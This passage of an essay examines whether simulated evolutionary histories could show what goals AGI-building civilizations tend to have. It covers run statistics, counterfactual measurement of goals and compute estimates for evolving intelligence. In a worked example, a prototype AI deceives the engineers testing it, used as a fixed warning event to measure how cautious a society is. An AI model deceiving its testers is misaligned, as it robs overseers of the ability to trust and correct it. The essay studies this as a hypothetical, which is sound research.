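2. Among planets, only some have the right size, climate and chemistry for complex life to develop quickly.
3. Among species, the first one able to build a civilization dominates its planet. It probably lives on land, is social and can grasp things.
4. Among regions, those with good farmland, energy and transport get ahead.
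5. Among states, those that reward innovation become richer and more advanced.
6. Among companies, a few gather most of the skills, capital and computing power.
7. Among individuals, a few gain influence over the first superintelligent AIs.

These writers add that any society has to deal with cheats and free riders, so norms of honesty and fairness may evolve in many places. Societies that never learn to cooperate may destroy themselves before they reach other stars. The writers claim that the range of likely values is narrower than people assume, though not that aliens would share our morality. They also claim that, without better evidence, we should expect another civilization to use its part of the universe about as well as we would use ours.

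How much the contests narrow the range of possible values depends on how strong they are, which nobody has measured. If each of the seven independently ruled out half of the remaining values, less than 1% would be left. If each ruled out only a quarter, about 13% would be left, which could still include some very alien values.

I also doubt that these contests select for values as strongly as for abilities. A founder who wants to glorify a god and one who wants to be rich both have to raise money and hire good engineers. And the description of the winners is based on the only planet where we know who won, so it may include traits they just happened to have. If octopuses had built the first civilization, for example, they might have concluded that intelligent life has to come from the sea.

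Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives reasons both for and against expecting competition to shape a society. Farming probably spread because farmers could feed more people on the same land and so won fights with hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Hardly anyone would have chosen this. But some constitutions and features of world religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi also notes that competition needs time to spread the institutions that suit a given level of technology. When technology changes quickly, the next level may arrive before those institutions have spread. The years before AGI may be such a period, so a society could reach AGI with institutions that it has largely by accident.

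Researchers could use simulated histories to test the argument directly. They would restart each world from before and after each contest and measure how much the winners' goals vary. If the winners' goals are as varied as those of the states that entered the contest, that contest does not constrain values.

### How much a thousand runs are worth

Suppose that in a thousand runs, no society ever gives up AI research voluntarily. That does not prove it impossible. If the true frequency is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no case in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can ask how large *p* could be before this chance falls below 5%:

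(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an outcome never occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is 3% for a hundred runs and 0.3% for a thousand. In Avida, none of 50 populations evolved EQU when it was the only function rewarded, which gives a bound of about 6% for those settings only.

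The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of the same simulator share its design errors, and adding more runs does not correct them. For example, if food grows back too quickly in every simulated world, hunger never drives anyone to revolt, and a thousand histories would all be misleading in the same way.

To estimate the damage, imagine picking a simulator at random from all those that competent teams might build. Let *r* be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same simulator. The average of *n* such runs is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

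*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 1,000 runs and *r* = 0.1, the effective number of runs is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. The upper bound on the frequency rises from 0.3% to roughly 30%. More runs hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 here. The researchers cannot discover *r* from one simulator, since an error that is the same in every run does not show up in the differences between them.

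Building several simulators helps much more. If 20 teams each run their own simulator 50 times, each team's runs count as 50/5.9, or about 8.5, independent runs. All 1,000 runs together count as about 169, and the upper bound falls to about 1.8%. This assumes the teams' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic if they have all read the same textbooks. Epstein notes that climate scientists and hurricane forecasters also combine models with different mechanisms to estimate a range of possible futures. But they can check their models against real weather, whereas nobody has a set of real civilizations to compare with the simulated ones.

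The main obstacle to any claim about how often something happens among real civilizations is the lack of data about them. Even a perfect simulator would need to start with the right mix of worlds. If half of real civilizations arise on ocean planets but only 1% of simulated ones do, the overall frequencies may be wrong even if each history is realistic. We can check the simulations only against our own civilization, which is not a random sample because we could only have found ourselves in a world that produced observers.

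A claim that some factor changes how often an outcome occurs is easier to support than a claim about the frequency itself, because some errors cancel out. If a simulation has too much food, and this makes all its societies 10 percentage points more likely to stay peaceful, the difference between worlds with one continent and worlds with several is still correct. The error does not cancel if it affects the two kinds of world differently, as it would if the extra food prevented wars between continents but had no effect on worlds with only one.

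### Measuring goals by changing the situation

The researchers would also need a way to tell what a society wants. They could copy the simulated world, change one thing in the copy, and compare what the agents do in each. This is more reliable than reading the society's laws and speeches, because people often say they want one thing and pursue another.

Suppose that a rich society sends food to a poor neighbour every winter. Its leaders say that nobody should starve, but they might really want the neighbour's loyalty. These two goals lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary winter, so the researchers have to create winters in which they don't:

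| Change in the copied world | If the society wants the neighbour fed | If it wants loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour has plenty of food | It stops sending food | It sends some other gift |
| The neighbour cannot find out who sent the food | It keeps sending food | It stops |

If the society keeps sending food in both cases, the shipments may be a custom, like the habit of walking west that keeps an island creature near water. The researchers would run each change many times, since one decision may depend on who happened to be at the meeting. They should also form their theory of the society's goals from some situations and test it on others, because they could always invent a goal that fits what the agents have already done.

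A single choice can also mislead because it may reflect a passing emotion or social pressure more than a lasting goal. Epstein thinks a plausible agent needs emotions, limited reasoning and susceptibility to other people's influence, so leaders who hoard food during a panic may be acting mainly out of fear. The researchers could repeat the choice with calmer leaders, or with the same leaders alone and in a crowd, to see what stays the same.

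The situations that matter most for AGI are ones the society has never been in. The researchers might give one group in a copied world a weapon the others cannot defend against, and see whether that group conquers the others, protects them or leaves them alone. This is only a rough substitute for the power AGI would bring, and agents who suspect a test may behave better than usual. The researchers also have to decide whose goals to measure, because if a small council will control the AGI, the wishes of the rest of the population may have little effect on the outcome.

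### A worked example: central authority and caution

Assadi gives a reason to think societies with a central authority might approach AGI more cautiously. Competing states may feel forced to use anything that gives them an advantage, whereas a world government could ban it. But a government without rivals might also become careless, since nobody outside it could object.

The researchers first have to define central authority and caution. A society has a central authority if one body can in practice stop any AI project in the world. To measure caution, the simulator arranges the same event in every history. Shortly before AGI, a prototype deceives the engineers testing it, and they find out. A society counts as cautious if all work on more powerful systems then stops until someone has found the cause of the deception.

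Comparing the histories that produced a central authority with those that did not would not be enough to show whether central authority makes societies more cautious. Societies whose members trust one another may be more likely both to unite and to listen to worried engineers, and they might have been just as cautious if they had stayed divided.

A better comparison uses pairs of worlds with the same past and the same people. For example, twenty teams could each build a simulator and find 50 histories in which the states vote on a union some decades before AGI and the result is nearly a tie. They would make two copies of each world just before the vote, then change a few votes so that the union passes in one copy, creating a central authority, and fails in the other. This would produce 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 continuations of history.

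Suppose that 60% of the united worlds stop work after the warning, compared with 45% of the divided ones, an average difference of 15 percentage points. Runs of one simulator share its errors, so the researchers should calculate the difference separately for each of the 20 simulators and measure how much the results vary. If the standard deviation of these 20 differences is 20 points, the 95% range for the average difference is about 6 to 24 points. Treating all 1,000 pairs as independent would give a range of roughly 11 to 19 points, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

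To test whether rivalry explains the difference, the researchers could then make a third copy of each world, in which the union fails but every state gets a cheap and reliable defence, including against AI. Assadi argues that states can ignore competitive pressure if defence is much easier than attack. If about 58% of these worlds stop work, nearly as many as with a central authority, then fear of rivals was probably the main reason the other divided worlds carried on. If the figure stays near 45%, the central authority must help in some other way, perhaps because one body can enforce a halt more easily than many.

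If the figure is 58%, the researchers can conclude that in these simulated worlds, among societies close to uniting, a central authority made a halt more common, mainly by removing the pressure to race. The result would not show that 60% of real united civilizations would stop, or that uniting would have the same effect in a society where most people oppose it. A halt also does not guarantee a good result, because a cautious world government may still give its AGI terrible goals. The finding would be a reason to look for the same effect in human history, for instance by comparing how states with and without serious rivals have handled other dangerous technologies.

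## The computing cost of evolving intelligence

Comparing united and divided worlds would take a thousand or more simulated histories, and nobody yet has the computing power to run even one. Most of the computation would go into evolving brains, before there is any society to study. Researchers have estimated this part as the computation needed to reproduce the activity of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past.

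### Counting neurons

The estimates multiply three numbers: the neurons alive at any one time, the operations per second needed to simulate one neuron, and the seconds that evolution took.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate the number of neurons in all animals mainly by counting insects, of which about 10¹⁹ are alive today. They give each insect the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is high, since many small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. Humans add very little to this total, since the fewer than ten million people alive before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

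The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than Hodgkin-Huxley. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units can take 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple one.

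Shulman and Bostrom then ask how fast a computer would have to be to get through a billion years of evolution in one year. It would have to run the world a billion times faster than real time, so with simple neurons the speed is

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second.

They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on the neuron model. The top of the range agrees with their figures, but the bottom looks like a mistake. Their least demanding model needs about 1 FLOP per second per neuron, which gives 10³⁴. The correction helps their argument that even a century of progress at the usual rate, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so a century would bring it to about 10³¹, almost the printed figure but a thousand times less than the corrected one.

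These figures are speeds in FLOP per second. Multiplying them by the roughly 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives a total of about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP with simple neurons, and from 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP with the others.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a lower estimate in a 2020 report on when AI might transform society. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. Cotra assumes that our average ancestor since the first neurons was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. She takes 10²¹ such animals alive at a time, 10⁴ FLOP per second for each, and 10¹⁶ seconds:

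10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra's estimate is about 3,000 times lower than Shulman and Bostrom's total with simple neurons. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have roughly thirty times fewer total neurons than Shulman and Bostrom's animals. Each neuron also takes about thirty times less computation, and the estimate covers a third as many years. Nobody knows enough about how simple a simulated neuron can be to say which estimate is better.

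Cotra gave this estimate a weight of 10% in her forecast, alongside several routes to AI that need less computing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that AI progress has since been faster than she assumed. That matters less here, because switching to a route that needs less computing would mean no longer running the same evolution experiment.

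Once intelligence has evolved, simulating the history that follows takes relatively little compute. Cotra estimates that a human brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, and if they lived thirty years on average, or about 10⁹ seconds, simulating all their brains would take 10³⁵ FLOP. That is a millionth of the compute needed for the worms, leaving aside any computers that the simulated people build and run.

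### The world around the brains

Both estimates cover only nervous systems. Sempere objects that neurons respond to what happens around an animal, so a simulator has to compute the surroundings too. Training a program to play Go, for example, requires simulating the board as well as running the player.

Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second to run. Running one such world for 10¹⁶ seconds would add only 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to Cotra's 10⁴¹, but one world could not hold 10²¹ worms. If every worm's surroundings took as much computation as one game of Minecraft, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Surroundings that took 10,000 FLOP per second per worm would be enough to double Cotra's figure, and that isn't much computation for soil, water, smells and other worms.

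Shulman and Bostrom doubt that closely copying nature is the best way to evolve intelligence. A designer could make an artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning, and might be able to test an animal's abilities with far less computation than it takes to simulate its whole life. They also consider letting simulated brains control robots in the real world, which would avoid having to simulate physics, but important stages of evolution might then take millions of years. Their argument for artificial worlds is reasonable if the aim is just to get intelligence. A simulated history also needs things that agents can farm, inherit or fight over, which a world of abstract problems would lack.

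*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues for counting far more than brains and their surroundings. Neurons have no special status in evolution, it says, because DNA is what evolves, and an animal's heart and gut affect whether its DNA survives just as its brain does. The essay therefore counts atoms: 10²⁸ per person, times 10¹⁰ people, times 10⁶ for other life and the environment, with one calculation per atom per second. It gives a total of 10⁷⁰, but multiplying these numbers by 10¹⁶ seconds gives 10⁶⁰, the figure that Ahuja and Schmidt list for the essay in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. One calculation per atom per second is very few, because programs that simulate molecules usually update every atom about 10¹⁵ times per simulated second.

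Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quotes an estimate by Mahoney that covers only the copying and expression of genes. About 10³¹ cells, each with a million DNA base pairs, copy themselves about every million seconds. Over three billion years, this makes 10⁴⁸ copying operations, or closer to 10⁵⁰ operations when Mahoney includes making RNA and proteins.

These counts measure everything nature did, and I think a simulation wouldn't need to repeat all of it. Avida's programs, for example, evolved logic functions without any chemistry. But nobody knows how much detail a simulation could leave out and still have intelligence evolve.

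### How far away this is

By September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times more. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, the gap would close in about 20 years:

| What the simulator reproduces | Operations | Years at fivefold growth |
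|---|---|---|
| Worm-like nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| 10²⁵ simple neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 25 |
| Copying of DNA, with RNA and proteins | 10⁵⁰ | 33 |
| 10²⁵ very detailed neurons for a billion years | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 36 |
| Every relevant atom, once a second | 10⁶⁰ | 48 |

A training run five times as large brings these figures only one year closer. The growth rate matters more, since Cotra's figure is 24 years away if growth is fourfold a year and 18 years away if it is sixfold.

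But this growth is very unlikely to last for 20 years. A current AI chip performs roughly a trillion FLOP per joule, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, more than a hundred million times what humanity uses in a year. Much of the recent growth has also come from higher spending, which can't keep rising so fast. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years for about 50 years. If spending stayed level, it would take nearly 120 years for falling prices to close the gap, more than twice as long as she expected prices to keep falling.

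The table's figures also depend on the assumption that simulated evolution uses each operation as well as natural evolution did. Past attempts give little reason to expect this. Yampolskiy describes a program that evolves other programs. It took 5,700 generations to produce one that printed "hi", and more than six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans". As of 2018, he had found no case of anyone evolving from scratch a program that would take a human programmer even an hour to write.

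### Paying for the worlds that fail

The calculation so far assumes that one attempt is enough to evolve intelligence. Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, but we would observe this however unlikely it was, because observers exist only where intelligence evolved. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a universe in which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

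Someone running these simulations therefore doesn't know how many worlds will fail before one succeeds. If one world in a thousand succeeds, the computation needed rises a thousandfold, which adds about four years if available computing grows fivefold a year. One in a million adds between eight and nine years. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate by Ege Erdil that the effect could multiply Cotra's figure by up to a million. If only one world in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds, no imaginable computer would be enough.

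People disagree about whether our own existence is evidence about these odds. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers of some kind. If all such observers live on planets where intelligence evolved, finding ourselves on one is no evidence that intelligence evolves often. Adding the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more observers exist, makes common intelligence overwhelmingly more probable than rare intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would hold even if other evidence favoured rare intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it. That is hard to accept, so they also look for evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption.

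Convergent evolution provides some evidence about how hard it is to evolve intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, which split from our line about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also clever. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Our existence required cleverness to evolve only in our own line. Because it also evolved in others, the step from simple nervous systems to animals like these is probably not extremely hard.

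Shulman describes three possibilities that this leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the level of a crow or chimpanzee, that step may be very hard, or the ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend. The last would be a problem for a simulator who designs a nervous system by hand, because every simulated world might lack the feature that made the ancestor's brain easy to extend. Shulman and Bostrom add that an octopus's intelligence could be a dead end, like a chess program that beats everyone at chess but can't be adapted to anything else. Some old fossil data also suggest that brains did not grow relative to bodies during the age of the dinosaurs, but only after the mass extinction that ended it. If so, crows and elephants may owe their intelligence to the same accident as we do.

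The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. One lock takes a hundred hours on average, and another takes one hour. We hear only from the people who open every lock in time. For them, both locks take about the same time on average, and about as much time is left over at the end. The leftover time therefore hints at the number of hard locks, but not at their difficulty.

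On Earth, intelligence took about 4.4 billion of the 5.5 billion years for which the planet is likely to be habitable. In a simple version of the model with *n* hard steps, the chance that a successful planet finishes this early is

(4.4/5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ.

For seven steps this probability is 21%, which matches Hanson's figure. For a hundred it is about one in five billion, so our ancestors can't have needed a hundred hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

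This limits the number of hard steps, but even one could be hard enough to make the experiment hopeless. The physicist Brandon Carter argues that there was probably at least one. We have no reason to expect the time intelligence typically takes to evolve to match the lifetime of a planet. If it were usually much shorter, we should have expected to appear earlier, so it is probably much longer and we were lucky. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence makes it less likely that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, but doesn't rule it out.

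A simulator could reduce the computing needed by saving the world after each success and restarting from there after a failure. If there were three equally long stages, each with a one in ten chance of success, starting from the beginning after every failure would take up to a thousand worlds on average. With saved worlds, ten tries at each stage would take about as much computing as ten complete worlds. The simulator would have to recognise each success, however, and Hannun warns that in a huge simulation with few built-in assumptions it may be hard to tell even whether evolution has begun. All the resulting societies would also share the same ancestors, so comparing them would reveal less about how much civilizations differ.

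### Shortcuts and the evidence they cost

Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineers could avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies. Natural selection mostly favoured things other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Avoiding this waste might reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to tell which. In a simulated history, though, some of this apparent waste may give the agents their goals, so removing it is a risk. Kwa would keep only the features that shaped human values. He can accept the risk more easily because he wants good successors more than an explanation of where goals come from.

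**Stronger selection.** A simulator could breed agents for intelligence instead of waiting until intelligence helps them reproduce. By a standard formula, a variant that gives its carriers a fraction *s* more offspring takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*, if it isn't lost by chance at the start. With a million agents and an advantage of 0.1%, that is about 28,000 generations. Raising the advantage to 10% by letting more intelligent agents have more children reduces this to about 280.

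This saves a lot of computation, but the agents now descend from winners of the simulator's test. A parent who neglected its children to practise puzzles would do well in such a world, so we could learn nothing about evolved minds in general from finding little parental love there. If the puzzles needed teamwork, the test could instead make agents more caring than they would otherwise be. A gentler method is to design the world so that intelligence helps agents survive and reproduce, without scoring anybody. For example, reducing random deaths would give agents more time to benefit from learning. They would still have to find food and mates and get along with their neighbours. Their goals would then be evidence about safe worlds, where patience and a good reputation are probably more useful than in dangerous ones.

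Shortening generations so that agents grow up in one year instead of twenty would cut the brain activity to be simulated per generation to a twentieth. (Running the same lives faster saves time but no computation.) The overall saving is limited because most of the computation in Cotra's estimate goes to simulating worms, which already breed within days. Shorter lives may also weaken selection for intelligence, because they leave agents less time to benefit from learning.

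A shorter childhood also removes much of what we would want to study. Human children depend on adults for years, and adults live alongside their children and often their grandchildren. That gives people time to teach and reasons to care what happens after they die. If short-lived agents built an AGI without regard for the distant future, we couldn't tell whether evolved societies tend to do this or whether shortening the agents' lives had caused it.

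**Starting from animal-level minds** would save much more. If the simulator started with something like the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, and simulated ten million individuals for six million years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the total would be about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. That is some 50,000 times less than Cotra's figure, and would be feasible in about 14 years at fivefold growth. The rest of the world would add to this, but the simulator could represent most other animals crudely. Starting at this point would also skip any hard steps that came earlier.

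Nobody knows how to build such an ancestor, and its designers would have to decide what it fears, whom it loves and how it treats strangers. If its descendants were jealous of rank, they might have inherited this from the design. The simulated histories could still show how culture and institutions change the goals that agents start with. To find out how much the starting point matters, researchers could begin some worlds with ape-like animals and others with animals more like crows, elephants or octopuses. If the societies had similar goals just before building AGI, the designers' choice would matter less. If their goals differed, researchers would need to know which kinds of animal usually build civilizations, and Earth provides only one example.

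Developers train modern AI models with gradient methods, which calculate how to adjust each number in a network to improve its score. Evolution has only random changes, most of which do nothing or make things worse. Gradient training therefore needs far less computation, and models trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP can already write software and prove theorems. Cotra's other estimates for AI, which don't involve repeating evolution, run from about 10²⁷ to 10³⁷ FLOP.

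But gradient training needs a score that someone has to choose. If the score is how well a model predicts human text, the goals and institutions that appear may come from that text, as they may in language-model societies. If it is how much food an agent collects, the designer has chosen which behavior to reward. The trained agents may still develop goals that nobody intended, but those would tell us about this kind of training rather than what evolution tends to produce.

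A compromise would let evolution choose what the agents find rewarding, while each agent learns during its life through gradient training. Each newborn would inherit drives, such as hunger, curiosity or pleasure in company, and learn how to satisfy them. Agents whose drives led them to have more surviving children would pass those drives on. This would keep much of the evidence about where goals come from without having to wait for a good learning method to evolve. It could still distort the result. A mild taste for dominance does little harm in an animal that learns slowly, but in one that learns very well it might cause so many fights that selection removes it. The agents could then reach AGI without a drive that slower learners would have kept.

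## When a simulator must be larger than what it simulates

Cotra's figure of about 10³⁵ FLOP for the brains of everyone who has ever lived leaves out the computers those people built, but a simulation of a history that ends with AI research has to include them. If an agent's computer adds two numbers and the agent acts on the result, the simulator has to get that result, usually by adding the numbers itself.

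A computer can simulate some things that are larger or faster than itself. Suppose a simulated data centre performs 10¹⁸ operations per second and the simulator's computer performs only 10¹⁶. If each simulated operation takes 100 real ones, a simulated second takes 10,000 real seconds, or nearly three hours. The simulated agents would not notice the delay, because their clocks and brains would slow down with everything else.

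The exact claim has two parts:

- To reproduce any state a system might be in, a simulator needs at least as much memory as the system has.
- To keep pace with a system whose calculations have no shortcut, a simulator must perform at least as many operations per second as the system does, multiplied by the overhead.

A simulator that lacks speed can still finish if it has enough time. One that lacks memory cannot run an exact simulation at all.

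### Counting states

A memory of *m* bits can be in 2ᵐ states, so a simulator needs at least *m* bits to represent each state separately. For example, three bits can be in eight states, but two bits can be in only four. If a two-bit machine is used to simulate a three-bit machine, at least two of the eight simulated states must correspond to the same state of the simulator. When those two lead to different futures, the simulator gets at least one of them wrong. In practice the simulator needs somewhat more than *m* bits, because it also has to store its own program.

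A particular state can take much less memory than the bound suggests. If every household in a simulated city owns the same encyclopaedia, the simulator can store the text once, along with any notes that households have written in their copies. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell proposes saving memory on simulated minds in a similar way. He expects memory to limit such simulations more than processing speed does. The graphics processors of 2022 could perform up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second from memory. He estimates that a thousand of them could run 100 to 1,000 agents in real time or faster, but only if the agents shared most of their skills, concepts and memories.

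Too much sharing would produce a hive mind, so Cannell suggests spreading the copies out, for example by putting 100 copies of one mind into 100 separate worlds. Agents would then learn almost 100 times faster than they should, which would be the main oddity. This arrangement may be acceptable for testing the design of a mind, but it would spoil a comparison of histories, because histories that share the same minds are not independent runs.

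Sharing also helps less once the agents train AI. Two companies that train different models store different numbers in memory, so there is little repetition for the simulator to exploit.

### Why no machine can always foretell itself

A simulator could use fewer operations than the computers it simulates if their calculations had shortcuts. For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes 999,999 additions, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer in three operations. A process without any such shortcut is computationally irreducible, an idea that *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) traces to the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) explains the principle as the claim that, for most non-trivial systems, the only way to predict what they will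 do before they do it is to perform every step on a faster machine.

Wolfram originally defined a process as computationally irreducible if nobody can know step *n* without going through all the steps before it. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) argues that this definition is too fragile, because a system would no longer count as irreducible if someone could reach step *n* by a trivially different path, even if that path saved no work. Zwirn and Delahaye offer a more robust definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). They prove that if a process is irreducible in their sense, no way of computing its *n*th state can be faster than simulating it, but this doesn't establish that any given process is irreducible.

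No forecaster can work quickly for every program. Suppose one could read the description of any program and predict, within one minute, whether that program will answer yes or no within two minutes. Someone could then write a program that runs the forecaster on its own description and gives the opposite answer before the two minutes are up. The forecast would be wrong, so nobody can build such a forecaster.

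Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses a version of this argument to show that any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. He thinks this is why people feel free: they usually cannot know what they will decide until they have thought it through. By the same reasoning, a machine cannot always predict its own output before producing it if it can consult the prediction and do the opposite. Some machines are still easy to predict, such as one that only prints the number seven.

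Physical computers face similar limits. Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* proves that no computer, even an infinitely fast one, can be guaranteed to predict every outside system correctly ahead of time. The proof involves two such computers and resembles the liar paradox. Gorard's *The Slowdown Theorem* makes a similar argument about a computer connected to a physical experiment, such as a particle bouncing off a sharp wedge.

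The contrary program can defeat the forecast only because it can read it. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict his choices, as long as she doesn't tell him her predictions before they come true. A simulator is in the same position if its results never reach the society it simulates. The proofs therefore don't rule out simulating a society that has large computers, though they do rule out a general method for doing so with little computation.

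### Computers that simulate themselves

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that an accurate simulation containing life would probably produce an intelligent species that builds its own simulations, and so on down a hierarchy. It concludes that nobody can exactly simulate a universe from inside it, however powerful computers become.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, reaches a more permissive result. He divides a universe into a computer, whose memory can grow as needed, and everything outside it, which has a finite number of possible states. He assumes that a computer could in principle calculate how the universe changes, and that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program.

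Any universe that can contain such a computer can simulate any universe whose changes are computable. A universe that can contain such a computer, and whose own changes meet a slightly stronger version of the computability condition, can also simulate itself. For any chosen moment, some program can compute the state of the whole universe at that moment, including the state of the computer running the program. Wolpert's proof uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows that programs can use their own descriptions, as the contrary program does.

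But the computer can finish only after the moment it describes. If it finished describing the universe's state at noon by noon itself, its memory at that moment would have to contain a complete description of both that memory and everything outside it, so the description would have to be longer than itself. If the computer finishes later, its memory has had time to grow and can hold a record of its smaller, earlier self. This is consistent with the memory bound. A computer with a fixed memory could not do the same for every state of its universe, because the universe always has more possible states than the computer alone.

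One of Wolpert's examples makes the result look less mysterious. The computer copies the state of the world outside and then merely counts until noon. Its own state at noon is easy to describe, because it has done nothing but count. In the afternoon it works out what happened to the outside world by noon and writes this down beside the record of its own state. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating. (A worse form is to wait until noon and copy down what the world looks like.)

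In another version, the computer keeps calculating. Each time it finishes describing one moment, it starts describing the moment at which it finished. Each description contains a copy of the computer at an earlier stage of its work. That copy's description contains a copy at a still earlier stage, and so on down to a copy that has only just started, so the chain of simulations ends. But the computer never catches up with the present, and it describes only some of the moments along the way.

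Wolpert's 2025 paper, published in a physics journal, covers what is mathematically possible and leaves open whether anyone could build such a computer. His results remove the logical objection to simulating agents who own computers that can run any program, and who may even use them to simulate worlds like the simulator's. The difficulty for the simulator is how much memory and time this takes.

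### How far behind the simulated society must stay

That difficulty is greatest at the end of the history, because a society needs far more computing when it trains AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a growth rate of fivefold a year for the computing used to train leading language models. If all of a society's computing grew at that rate until it reached AGI, 80% of the total would take place in the last year and 96% in the last two.

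Suppose that computing grows fivefold a year both in the real world and in the simulated one. The simulator runs 100 histories at once in real time, with an overhead of 100. It then needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much computing as one simulated society has. The simulator itself had a ten-thousandth of its present computing about 5.7 years ago, since

ln(10,000) / ln(5) ≈ 5.7.

Each simulated society must therefore stay about 5.7 years behind the simulator. If the histories run at 1,000 times real speed, the simulator needs 10 million times as much computing as one society has, and the lag is about 10 years. At that speed a simulated year lasts less than nine hours, so the simulator must have nearly all its computing before it starts, rather than adding more as the societies grow.

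Fivefold growth may be too fast for this purpose. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have also been getting 1.4 times longer each year, so the speed behind them has grown only about 3.6-fold. The growth of a single site or of chip sales gives lower rates still. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months. With slower growth, the same factor of 10,000 takes more years to make up:

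| What grows | Growth per year | Lag in real time | Lag at 1,000 times real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in leading training runs | 5-fold | 5.7 years | 10.0 years |
| The same, allowing for longer runs | 3.6-fold | 7.2 years | 12.7 years |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | 7.8 years | 13.6 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 10.1 years | 17.6 years |

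These rates could change. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also warns that growth at the leading AI companies could slow once they use a larger share of the world's computing. If growth on both sides fell to 50% a year, the lag in real time would be about 23 years.

The example ignores several things that could change the result:

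- It counts only the agents' computers. Their brains, bodies and surroundings need computing too.
- It assumes that the simulator uses all its computing for this purpose. If it can spare only 1%, the lag at fivefold growth is 2.9 years longer.
- It treats memory as plentiful, although Cannell expects memory to run short first.
- It uses one overhead for everything. If the simulator could run the agents' programs directly on its own chips, the overhead might be close to 1 and the lag would fall to 2.9 years. If it had to follow the electrons in every simulated transistor, the overhead would be enormously higher.
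- It assumes that all the societies reach their peak at the same time. Running the histories one after another would also shorten the lag by 2.9 years but would take a hundred times as long.
- It says nothing about how much computing AGI takes. A simulated society might discover a cheaper method than we do, or a more expensive one.

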